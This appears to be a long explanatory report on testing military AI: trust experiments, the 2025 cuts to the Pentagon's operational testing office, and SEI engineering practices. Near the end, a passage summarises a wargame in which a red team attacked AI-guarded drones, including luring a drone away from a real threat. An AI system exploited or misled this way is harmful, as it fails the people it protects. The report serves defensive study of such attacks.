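| Correct alerts | 76 | 12 | 88 |
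| Alerts the operator accepts | 70 | 18 | 88 |

The system is right 88 percent of the time, and the operator accepts 88 percent of its alerts. Although these totals match, the operator accepts alerts at nearly the same rate in fog as in clear weather. In fog, only 12 alerts are correct but the operator accepts 18, so at least six of the vehicles accepted as enemy are not.

The right amount of reliance also depends on the operator's alternatives. An operator who can walk over and look at the vehicle has little reason to accept a doubtful alert. If the operator can't identify vehicles in fog any better than the camera can, distrusting the camera won't improve the identification, and the sensible choice may be to hold fire. Testers therefore need to know how reliable the machine is in each condition, how well people do without it, and how operators respond to its advice.

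### Measuring the team

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, gave testers a catalog of things to measure. In their example, a drone searches a collapsed building for survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them from the rubble and carries them to a medic. Testers could count the people rescued, but the count wouldn't show how the drone chose where to search or how the drone, robot and medic coordinated when conditions changed. A mission can also succeed even though the machine performed poorly, perhaps because a person made up for its errors.

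The catalog therefore covers the people, the machines and the team they form. It separates what they can do before the mission from how they work during it and what they achieve. The table gives a selection.

| | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Clear roles, compatible knowledge of the mission | Training, experience with the machine | Sensors, knowledge of the mission |
| Interaction | Shared trust, transfer of work between members | Trust, attention, fatigue | Awareness of the situation, use of power and computing |
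| Performance | Mission success, speed, quality of joint decisions | Errors, reliance on the machine | Errors, speed |

The catalog lists trust and reliance in separate rows because trust is an attitude, and a tired operator might rely on a machine without trusting it. The catalog also covers intervention, meaning how often teammates step into each other's work. Earlier research found that some intervention improves a team's results but too much harms them, so testers can't assume that more corrections by an operator are better. The catalog helps testers choose measures, but they still have to decide what result would be good enough for a given mission.

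### IDA's trust questionnaire

IDA developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) to measure trust as an attitude. People rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about how well the user understands what the system should do, its capabilities, its limitations, and how it carries out tasks. The other five are about performance, including whether the system helps the user reach goals, behaves consistently, works as it should, gives information the user is comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises the user.

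In 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers fell into the two expected groups, understanding and performance, and the scores predicted scores on related measures. This is a reasonable first validation, but it does not show that people with high scores rely more on a machine when they have something to lose.

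*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) nevertheless recommended TOAST that April for any person using any system, including for predicting when operators would misuse or neglect a machine. In July, Porter and Fealing published an experiment under the same main title that did not support the recommendation. They recruited people online to sort full cartridges from empty casings in an imaginary factory and analyzed results from 294 of them. An automated sorter called Helper proposed a destination for each item. Participants could accept the proposal or press a key and sort the item themselves after a one-second delay. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for half the participants and 60 percent of the time for the other half. Some participants read an explanation of how their version worked.

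Questionnaire scores did reflect the quality of the machine. After this first round, they fell among people with the 60 percent Helper and stayed about the same among people with the 90 percent Helper. Participants then had to choose, for each set of four items, whether to sort the items themselves or have Helper do it. The penalty for a mistake varied from 1 point to 100. After this round, questionnaire scores fell in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before.

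The final scores had almost no correlation with the measure of reliance (−0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' choices also changed little with the stakes. Between 56 and 69 percent chose to sort by hand at each penalty level, even though the largest penalty was a hundred times the smallest.

This result counts against using TOAST to predict behavior, but the experiment was a weak test. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by the slope of a curve, which describes how quickly people switched to manual sorting as penalties rose. If they fitted the curve to each person's choices, someone who always used Helper and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero. The penalties came in random order, which may also have affected people's choices. Another 120 people quit before the end, most of them from the groups that received the explanation.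 Participants were playing for a bonus of at most a dollar.

A larger problem is that TOAST records how well people believe they understand a machine, so an operator who is confident but wrong about its limitations will get a high score for understanding. Testers could detect such errors by asking factual questions, such as whether the camera still works in fog, and comparing the answers with test results.

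Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), at the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory, wrote that it was unclear how closely the trust people report matches their use of automation. To compare the two, they had 17 active-duty aviators complete four trials in a simulated flying task.

### Would people rather work with a better player?

Lincoln Laboratory researchers studied trust using Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player can see a partner's cards but not their own, and the team tries to build five colored piles in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can communicate only through a limited number of hints about color or number, so they have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint or card.

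For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and its developers designed the training to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers varied the order of the partners and did not tell participants which one they were playing with.

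The researchers expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it. The scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust. Participants' ratings of how well the AI was playing did not correlate significantly with the score. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most. One typical comment was "I hate working with this thing".

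With only 29 participants, many of them experienced players, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Its preference result is still useful because a program office might otherwise assume that operators perform better with the system they like better. Dislike can also matter in ways that three card games wouldn't reveal, since a crew that finds a machine exhausting may switch it off during a long mission.

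Learned agents can be more popular than rule-based ones, contrary to a common reading of the 2021 experiment. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight AI partners with 241 people, each of whom played four games with one partner and four with another. A family of learned partners called Off-Belief received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The paper also describes the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021.

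The larger study confirmed that a team's score explains little of what people think of a partner. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Agents that more often discarded a card they had enough information to identify as playable got much lower ratings. Participants could also press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI had enough information to identify the card as unplayable.

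Siu and colleagues suggest using such findings to train AI partners that people will accept. They consider training the AI to avoid moves that only look like mistakes, or warning the human partner about those moves and explaining the reasons for them. Explaining is safer for calibrating trust, because a machine that avoids every odd-looking move may be easier to trust without being any more reliable, and it may give up some of its best moves.

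### Can people check the rules a robot follows?

Formal specifications state in mathematical logic what a machine must or must never do. An operator might not need to trust the machine's behavior if someone could read these rules in advance and confirm that they were safe. But someone still has to check that the specification is right, because a proof can't establish that.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 participants could judge whether every plan that obeyed a specification would win a game of capture the flag. Participants saw the game on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's robots. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. A rule that tells a robot to reach the flag and avoid the red team, for example, does not guarantee a win, because the robot could obey it and never bring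 the flag home.

Each participant judged 30 cases and could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Since half the specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose, which are the cases a safety reviewer most needs to catch.

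Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting them as a decision tree measurably improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but these 13 participants were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. They would probably have rated their own understanding highly on a questionnaire.

The experts in the study were not necessarily practiced at checking specifications by hand, and everyone was new to this task. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the same error rates would occur with real robots, but the specifications they used were simpler than most real robots would need. They also found 25 relevant papers that called temporal logic interpretable. None included a test of that claim on people other than the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues recommend trying different formats,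 such as asking people to choose the valid specification from several or showing them examples of behavior a specification allows.

None of these experiments included an assistant built on a language model, so they are all dated in that respect. Even a newer study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), used older kinds of game-playing partners in its Hanabi portion. Its 94 players each had two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The language models that help military staff find likely targets can produce arguments for a recommendation in fluent English. Testers can't learn from card games with silent partners whether such arguments help an officer notice a bad recommendation or make the officer more likely to accept it.

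### The SEI's center for calibrated trust

In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards then existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The center was to develop such standards, along with methods for gathering evidence that a system is safe and reliable before the military fields it. It planned experiments that would combine real equipment with simulation and keep people involved.

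Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said that people must understand an AI system's capabilities and limitations to use it responsibly. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that she also told a conference the department had to consider different ways of dividing work between people and machines. Her aims are close to Tate's, since both want trust to match a machine's abilities, which requires measuring the operator as well as the machine.

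In April 2025 the center published a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. *CaTE Guidebook from SEI library* (2026), a catalog entry, lists it as the center's main published product. According to its full title, the guidebook is meant to promote trustworthiness, which is a property of the weapon, but calibrated trust also depends on the crew. A developer could make every improvement a guidebook might suggest and still not know how operators will respond to an alert late in a long watch.

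Judging whether operators trust a machine the right amount is hard partly because good machines rarely fail. If a weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000, testers would have to observe about 50,000 identifications to see how operators respond to 50 mistakes. Testers can save time by planting false identifications, but operators who see many of them will learn to be suspicious. People who know they are in an experiment may also pay closer attention than they would on duty. A more realistic trial would spread a few planted errors over weeks of ordinary work, but it would take far more of a crew's time than a nine-item questionnaire.

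## What did the 2025 cuts do to independent testing?

In 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing lost most of its civilian staff, and for a time it also lost the IDA analysts who did much of its technical work. Government auditors have since found that the office can no longer oversee weapons as broadly or in as much depth. They have not identified any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

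### What the office does, and what IDA supplied

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the usual name for the office) in 1983, after several weapons had failed in combat or in testing. The armed services run the tests themselves. The office decides whether a test plan is adequate, confirms that the services carried it out, and evaluates the results, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Manufacturers may not take part in operational tests. A major program can't go beyond a first batch, often a tenth of the planned purchase, until Congress has received the office's evaluation.

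The office has no veto, although CBS News described this step as a "signoff". The defense secretary can order full production of a weapon with serious deficiencies, as happened with the F-35 fighter. The office's influence comes mostly from its independence and its reports, including an annual one that the law requires to be unclassified. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that the services test thoroughly partly because the office will tell Congress if they don't.

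A few dozen officials could not do all this for more than 200 programs without help. IDA's Operational Evaluation Division had nearly 200 researchers, including statisticians, engineers, computer scientists and psychologists, according to IDA's undated page *Operational Evaluation Division*. Some researchers followed whole groups of programs for the office. One of the division's leaders had helped manage a portfolio of Army and Marine Corps programs and had twice worked as a technical adviser inside the office, according to IDA.

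IDA also ran the repository of the Pentagon's raw operational test data. Officials who needed results from an old trial to judge a new one got them through IDA, a contractor.

### The memo and the terminated tasks

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 15 military personnel and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. Everyone else was to receive a layoff notice within seven days. Contracting officers also had seven days to end all contractor personnel support. After a 60-day "acclimation period," the office could ask to restore some of that support, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

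In early June the Pentagon sent IDA a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. Norton Schwartz, the retired Air Force general who was then IDA's president, told employees that IDA could not maintain its current staffing without the money. According to CBS News, IDA had considered such an outcome unlikely. IDA's spokesman confirmed that week that the workforce would shrink, but said IDA had not yet dismissed anyone.

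Some of the work later resumed. *Weapon Systems Testing*, a June 2026 audit by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. The waiting period in the memo was about as long, so the office may have asked for the repository back as soon as it could. By the time of the audit, GAO was again describing IDA as providing analytical support to the office.

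The Operational Evaluation Division also survived. IDA appointed a new director for it in April 2026, according to its *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026). A month later, IDA's president mentioned periods of transition at the division and another IDA center while praising an administrator in *Dawn Nunnery Receives the 2025 President's Award for Excellence* (2026). But no public source lists the analytical tasks that resumed or gives the number of IDA employees who left, so outsiders can't tell how much of the division's expertise the office can still use.

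### What the auditors found

GAO published the number of civilian positions in each of the office's units before the memo, just after it, and in January 2026.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
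| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit has nearly recovered, while the land unit has about a quarter of its former positions.

Press reports put the office's size before the cuts at anywhere from 94 to 126 because they counted different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* lists 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. CBS News gave 118 civilian employees. GAO's table totals 89 and does not account for the other 37 authorized positions. The memo therefore cut the office by about half or about three quarters, depending on the starting figure and whether military staff are included.

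The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024. Not all of the drop meant less scrutiny, because some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled others, and the office had merged some entries. The office removed other programs because it decided they no longer needed its attention. For example, it dropped a chemical weapons detector in July 2025 because the detector's development had stabilized.

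POGO reports that the number of programs on the list for operational testing fell from 251 to 152. Other programs remain on the list only for live-fire tests, which measure how well a weapon destroys its target or survives a hit. These now include the Army's new XM7 rifle. POGO has good reason to question the rifle's removal from operational testing, because the office's previous annual report found that the rifle, with its computerized sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

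Officials who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs to follow, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that they named electronic warfare as a gap. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where its staff work on classified programs. The officials said these changes raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They know their own workload well, but they were also defending their office, and GAO did not test their prediction against any fielded weapon.

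The services may also avoid operational testing by using the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition". In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of these programs. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs using that route.

### Was the work redundant?

The Pentagon argued that the services already have their own test organizations and that a second layer slowed the delivery of weapons. Its statement said the cuts would return the office to its original role as an oversight body. In a November 2025 speech on weapons buying, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops also face danger while they wait years for a well-tested weapon.

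Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years, that it was burdensome as well as useful, and that scaling it back might make some sense. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office who severely criticized the cuts, also acknowledged that it performed many "unstated functions", such as finding new test technology for services that lacked the people to find it themselves.

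None of this shows that two thirds of the positions were redundant. The memo cites an internal review, but the Pentagon has not published it. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the analysis behind the cuts and pointed out that the department had missed a deadline to explain the effects to Congress. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had also questioned the cuts in June 2025. Congress created a separate testing office because the services' testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon.

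The promised saving was more than $300 million a year, from an office that cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News. Budget figures don't yet show a saving that large. In the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the operational testing account falls only from $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 to $336.1 million in fiscal 2026. The department requested $112.4 million for fiscal 2027, which would cut the account by two thirds but still save less than $300 million. The office may have saved more than these figures suggest, because an appropriation isn't the same as money spent.

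Congress, by contrast, used the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 to require the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, including money for contracts with FFRDCs. A budget of $112.4 million seems unlikely to pay for IDA's support on anything like its earlier scale.

The office published its annual report in March 2026, though Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, had doubted that 30 people could manage its legal duties, "especially the annual report". The new report is over a hundred pages shorter than the previous 498-page report, but it covers programs across all the services.

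### What the cuts meant for AI

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is the best public evidence on the first months after the memo. The office approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of individual systems. It rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 cases, about the same share as in the previous nine years. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the fiscal year, which began in October 2024, had passed before the cuts. The ratings also come from the office whose capacity is in doubt.

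The report contains one clear case of lost oversight. In August 2025, military testers assessed the cyber defenses of the department's cloud-based office software, but DOT&E could not observe the assessment "due to staffing shortages". The software handles email and documents and is not an AI-enabled weapon. Still, losing an observer matters more when test results are hard to interpret, as they often are for AI.

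The office wrote that testers needed more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also asked for more AI knowledge on cyber test teams and better simulated ranges for autonomous systems. IDA's division had people with several of these skills. But the office did not blame the cuts for the shortages, and it had warned for years that testing methods lagged behind complex software. It plans to study how the recent workforce reductions affected expertise in emerging technology.

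The reorganization also abolished a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times. Its closure probably affected AI testing more directly than the loss of any one program's overseer, but no public document shows which of its duties other units took over. The office had finished much of its rule-writing by then. In its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024, DOT&E said it expected to publish a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems by early fiscal 2025, months before the memo.

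Developmental testing of AI continued under a different office, which IDA also supports and which the memo did not affect. That office published its guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025, four months after the cuts. But a guidebook can't replace an independent reviewer who attends a particular drone's trial and tells Congress if it shot at the wrong vehicles.

The greater danger for AI may be that some programs never reach the oversight list. A large budget puts a program on the list, and the office can add cheaper ones that are important in combat or interest Congress. Software that recommends targets might cost far less than a ship and still influence many more decisions to use force. Each added program takes staff time, and so does the retesting that IDA recommends after software updates, so an office with 45 civilian positions has a reason to leave these programs to the services.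 This is a prediction, and no public evidence yet shows that an AI-enabled weapon escaped testing or failed in the field because of the cuts.

### Fewer people to keep the reports

In August 2025 the Pentagon also cut the Defense Technical Information Center, which has collected the military's technical knowledge since 1945 and stores many FFRDC reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered it to keep only 40 civilian positions. It had employed 193 people in September 2024, according to Defense One's *Pentagon slashes staff of R&D repository by nearly 80%*. The department expected to save $25 million. Michael called the center's organization "unfocused" and said its old information system could not take advantage of AI. People still have to catalog reports and apply the rules on who may see them, though better search would help readers. There are no public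 figures on whether new reports now take longer to appear.

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. A defense official told Responsible Statecraft (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*) that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, since language models are good at such compilation, but it is a weak reason to remove the links, because copies of the older reports had been public for years and the files still opened at their old addresses in mid-August. POGO reposted the reports and argued that the removal appeared to break laws requiring an unclassified report that the public can read. The defense official would not say whether future annual reports would be available only to people with a military access card.

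## What does the Software Engineering Institute mean by AI engineering?

With fewer independent testers, more depends on how carefully developers build and check their own systems. The SEI has worked on this since 2019 under the name AI engineering. Dzombak (2021), in *AI Engineering*, defined it as a field of research and practice that combines software engineering, systems, computer science and human-centered design to build AI "in accordance with human needs for mission outcomes". In practice it covers everything besides model training that a team has to do to build, field and maintain an AI system dependably.

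The SEI was responding to prototypes that work in a demonstration and then fail in service. For example, a data scientist might show a commander an image classifier that gets 95 percent of stored pictures right. A year later, the classifier might prove too slow for a drone's processor and unreliable in snow, and its author might have changed jobs, with nobody left who knows which pictures it was trained on. The SEI (2020) described AI at the time as often hastily deployed and hard to replicate, verify and validate. In *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, Gaston (2021) used a software industry diagram of how a model gets into production and asked where the testing was in it.

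### Eleven practices from 2019

*AI Engineering*, a 2019 paper by Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, lists 11 foundational practices for government decision makers. The first is to decide whether the problem needs AI at all, since a simpler tool might solve it better. A team that does need AI should include subject experts, data scientists and data architects as well as software engineers. It should choose algorithms for what the model has to do rather than for their popularity, and expect to spend a great deal of time and money on data.

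Other practices concern the system's later life. Teams should monitor it continuously for attacks, and save versions of the data and models so that they can undo a change or explain a past decision. They should collect users' corrections, and design the output so that people can tell how uncertain it is. They should keep components loosely coupled so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The last two practices are to pay for constant change throughout the system's life, and to treat ethics as a matter for designers as well as policymakers.

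Horneman and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is ordinary software engineering, but they argue that machine learning makes familiar problems worse. Data and models may change often while the surrounding software stays the same, and parts that look separate depend on each other through the data. For example, if a supplier changes how a camera compresses its pictures, a classifier may become less accurate without any program reporting an error.

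The list is advice from experienced people and contains no measurements. Horneman and colleagues write that teams significantly underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times", but they give no source for the figure.

### From a list to three pillars

A 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security produced the three pillars that the SEI has used since: human-centered, scalable, and robust and secure. In October 2020 the SEI announced that it would lead a national initiative on AI engineering, with money and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The initiative was to write a multiyear research plan and produce tools and methods. The SEI created an AI division in mid-2021 and made Gaston its director, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division,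 Names Director* (2021).

That summer the SEI also published a white paper on each pillar. Dzombak, who led the work, said the papers set out open questions and gaps (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*). The pillars were therefore a research agenda, and a program office could not have used them to check a contractor's work.

Each pillar has three focus areas. The tasks in the table are examples for an imaginary drone that patrols the fence of a military base and alerts a guard when its image classifier detects an unidentified person.

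| Pillar | Focus area | A task for the fence drone |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centered | Context of use, and changes in it | Find out how many alerts a guard can check on a night shift |
| Human-centered | Human-machine teaming | Decide when the drone may leave its route without asking |
| Human-centered | Critical oversight | Name the person who can ground the drone |
| Scalable | Management of data and models | Record which images trained each version |
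| Scalable | Development across an organization | Let other bases reuse the images and test code |
| Scalable | Algorithms and infrastructure | Fit the classifier to a small processor and battery |
| Robust and secure | Robustness | Prepare for fog, glare and a damaged camera |
| Robust and secure | Design for security | Protect the training images from tampering |
| Robust and secure | Testing and analysis | Test each release on the drone itself |

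The human-centered pillar is the vaguest of the three, but Smith (2022), in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, turned it into design rules. A system should be easy to put into a safe state and hard to put into an unsafe one, and people should be able to override and reverse its significant decisions. Before anything goes wrong, a team should decide who can report a problem, who can turn the system off and whom they must tell. Smith also expected people to gain calibrated trust if designers were open about a system's limitations. That is too optimistic, given the experiments in which explanations raised or lowered trust for the wrong reasons.

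The pillars can also conflict. A larger model may recognize people in more kinds of weather but need more computing power than a small drone can carry. Gaston illustrated this by showing a Black Hornet, a helicopter drone that fits in one hand, beside a chart of the fast-growing computing power behind the largest AI models.

He also compared the pillars with a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety. The list included alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Of the SEI's nine focus areas, critical oversight is the closest to alignment.

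### One classifier, from requirements to retraining

If the base commander asks for a drone that "reliably detects intruders", no one can test whether a drone meets that requirement, because it doesn't specify how reliably, at what distance or in what weather. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, recommend writing each requirement as a short scenario, a technique software architects already use. A scenario has six parts: an event, its source, the conditions, the component affected, the response, and a measure of success. For the drone, it might state that when a person walks within 100 meters of the fence on a clear night, the classifier must flag the person within two seconds on at least 95 percent of passes.

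The SEI built this technique into Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), a free tool and procedure developed with the Army's AI Integration Center. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps. Developers and their customers first agree on how accurate the model must be. The developers improve the model until it is that accurate. Both sides then meet again to agree on what the rest of the system requires, such as speed or tolerance of bad images. The developers test those requirements, and the software compiles a report. For each requirement, the tool stores the measurement, the acceptable range and the result, so a reader can see which evidence supports which claim.

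The second meeting matters most for the drone. Maffey and colleagues give the example of a model that is accurate enough but too slow, which a team may discover only when it connects the model to the rest of the system. At the meeting, the drone's engineers can tell the data scientists about the processor before anyone spends months on a model that won't run on it.

The scenarios also help the team decide what data to collect. If the drone must work at night, the team needs night images from every stretch of the fence, including some of people crouching or wearing camouflage. The team also follows the 2019 practices by recording where each image came from and which version of the classifier used it.

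Turri, Dzombak and colleagues complained in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022) that tests of models often rely on incomplete measures and take place apart from the rest of development. Brower-Sinning and colleagues illustrate a fuller set of tests with an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. Their tests transfer easily to the drone.

| Quality | Test for the flower app | Version for the drone |
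|---|---|---|
| Equal performance everywhere | At least 90% correct in each section of the garden | At least 90% correct on each stretch of fence |
| Blurred images | Same success rate at three levels of blur | Same test, for vibration in flight |
| Faulty camera | Same success rate with red, green or blue missing | Same test |
| Small computer | No more than 30% of the processor and 512 MB of memory | The drone's own limits, with its flight software running |
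| Understandable results | A heat map of the pixels that mattered most | A heat map with each alert, so the guard can see whether a shadow caused it |

In the blur and camera tests, Brower-Sinning and colleagues want equal success rates on good and bad images, and they check this with a significance test at the usual 0.05 threshold. But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the rates are equal. Suppose the classifier recognizes 45 of 50 people in sharp images and 39 of 50 in blurred ones. It misses more than twice as many people in the blurred images, yet the *p*-value is about 0.10, so a team that reads anything above 0.05 as equality would pass it. With 500 images of each kind and the same success rates, the classifier would clearly fail, so a team could pass more easily by testing less. It would be safer to require evidence that blur lowers the success rate by no more than,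 say, three percentage points.

Once the drone is flying, its surroundings will begin to differ from the training images, as when snow covers the ground or the base puts up new lights. Engineers call this change drift. *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, an index of the SEI's blog posts, describes Portend, an open-source toolset the SEI built to simulate drift before deployment and help a team choose measurements that will reveal it later. SEI researchers have also written about detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. With such detection, the drone could alert the guard that the classifier is unreliable in present conditions instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

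Horneman and colleagues recommend collecting users' corrections automatically and retraining on them. For this drone, retraining on the guard's corrections would probably reduce false alarms, but it might also make the classifier miss more people. In a week the guard might mark 30 alerts as false and confirm 10. If five other people walked past without causing an alert, the guard would not know about them, and they would not be in the new training data. To find such misses, the team could label a random sample of footage that caused no alert, or send soldiers to walk the fence at known times.

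After retraining the model, the team runs its regression tests. If the new version does worse on one stretch of fence, the team can restore the old one. These steps are routine in software development. The SEI's contribution is mostly to get data scientists to take them too, and to agree on the tests before they build the model.

### Finding hazards with System Theoretic Process Analysis

An intruder can still get past a drone whose classifier passes every test. For such cases the SEI recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Traditional analyses often look for parts that might break. Schulker (2024) explains in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* that STPA was designed for combinations of hardware, software and people in which losses can occur even when every part works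 properly. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysts can start the analysis early and refine it as the design becomes more detailed.

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) applied the security version of the method to a group of drones that guard a base. They began with four losses to prevent: death or injury, damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and the leak of sensitive information. Next they listed hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The drones might fly too close to the ground or other objects, miss hostile activity, report activity that isn't there, send information over an insecure channel or to the wrong people, or fall into enemy hands.

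The analysts then drew the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and receives information. One operator supervises all the drones through an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks. The operator states an intention, the agent turns it into mission commands, and the flight control system moves the drones. Status reports and alerts travel back to the operator, and a computer vision model supplies the detections.

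Analysts can use the diagram to ask how each command or alert could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when not needed, mistimed, or too short or too long. The first unsafe control action in the table comes from Walsh and colleagues. The other three actions, and all the causes and constraints, are illustrative examples, though the first cause resembles one they found in their exercise.

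| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible cause | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert when an unidentified person is present | Missed hostile activity | The drone has left its route to inspect something else | Another drone covers the gap first |
| An alert when no one is there | False report | The classifier mistakes a deer for a person | The guard checks the image before sending troops |
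| An alert that comes too late | Missed hostile activity | The agent is still handling earlier detections | Detections of people go straight to the guard |
| An alert that ends too soon | Missed hostile activity | The person steps behind a tree | Only the guard can close an alert |

Only the second cause is a classifier error, and even there the constraint applies to the guard. A team that spent its whole budget on a more accurate classifier would still have the other three problems.

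Walsh and colleagues tested the method in a wargame. A blue team used it to choose defenses for the drones, and a red team with incomplete knowledge of the design used a modified version to plan attacks. The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

In one successful attack, the red team lured a drone away from the real threat by exploiting the drones' tendency to investigate anything ambiguous. The attack didn't require any component to malfunction, and the blue team had no defense against it. An attempt to pass intruders off as friendly troops failed because the blue team had given its own forces markers that the drones could recognize. The blue team also overlooked the possibility that a drone might become uncontrollable, which the red team listed as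 a hazard.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA helps defenders anticipate attacks, but their exercise can't establish that because no blue team tried to defend the drones without it or with another method. The exercise also seems to have taken place on paper, since they judged that one attack needed practical testing to determine whether it would work. Defenders who had finished their analysis still missed about half of what an opposing team thought of, so a program office shouldn't accept a completed STPA as proof that a system is safe.

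### Language models, agents and buying AI

The SEI's interest in STPA for AI began with language models. Military planning orders can run to more than 100 pages, and Schulker asked whether a language model that answers questions about them could save staff time. He found plenty of general principles, benchmarks and toolkits for safe AI, but it was unclear which mattered for this use. STPA gives developers a way to decide. Suppose the loss is a failed mission, and the hazard is a plan that ignores a restriction in the orders. The model could cause this by leaving the restriction out of an answer. The developers could then require every answer to link to the relevant passages. They could also test how often the model omits a restriction, which would matter much more than its score on a general knowledge benchmark.

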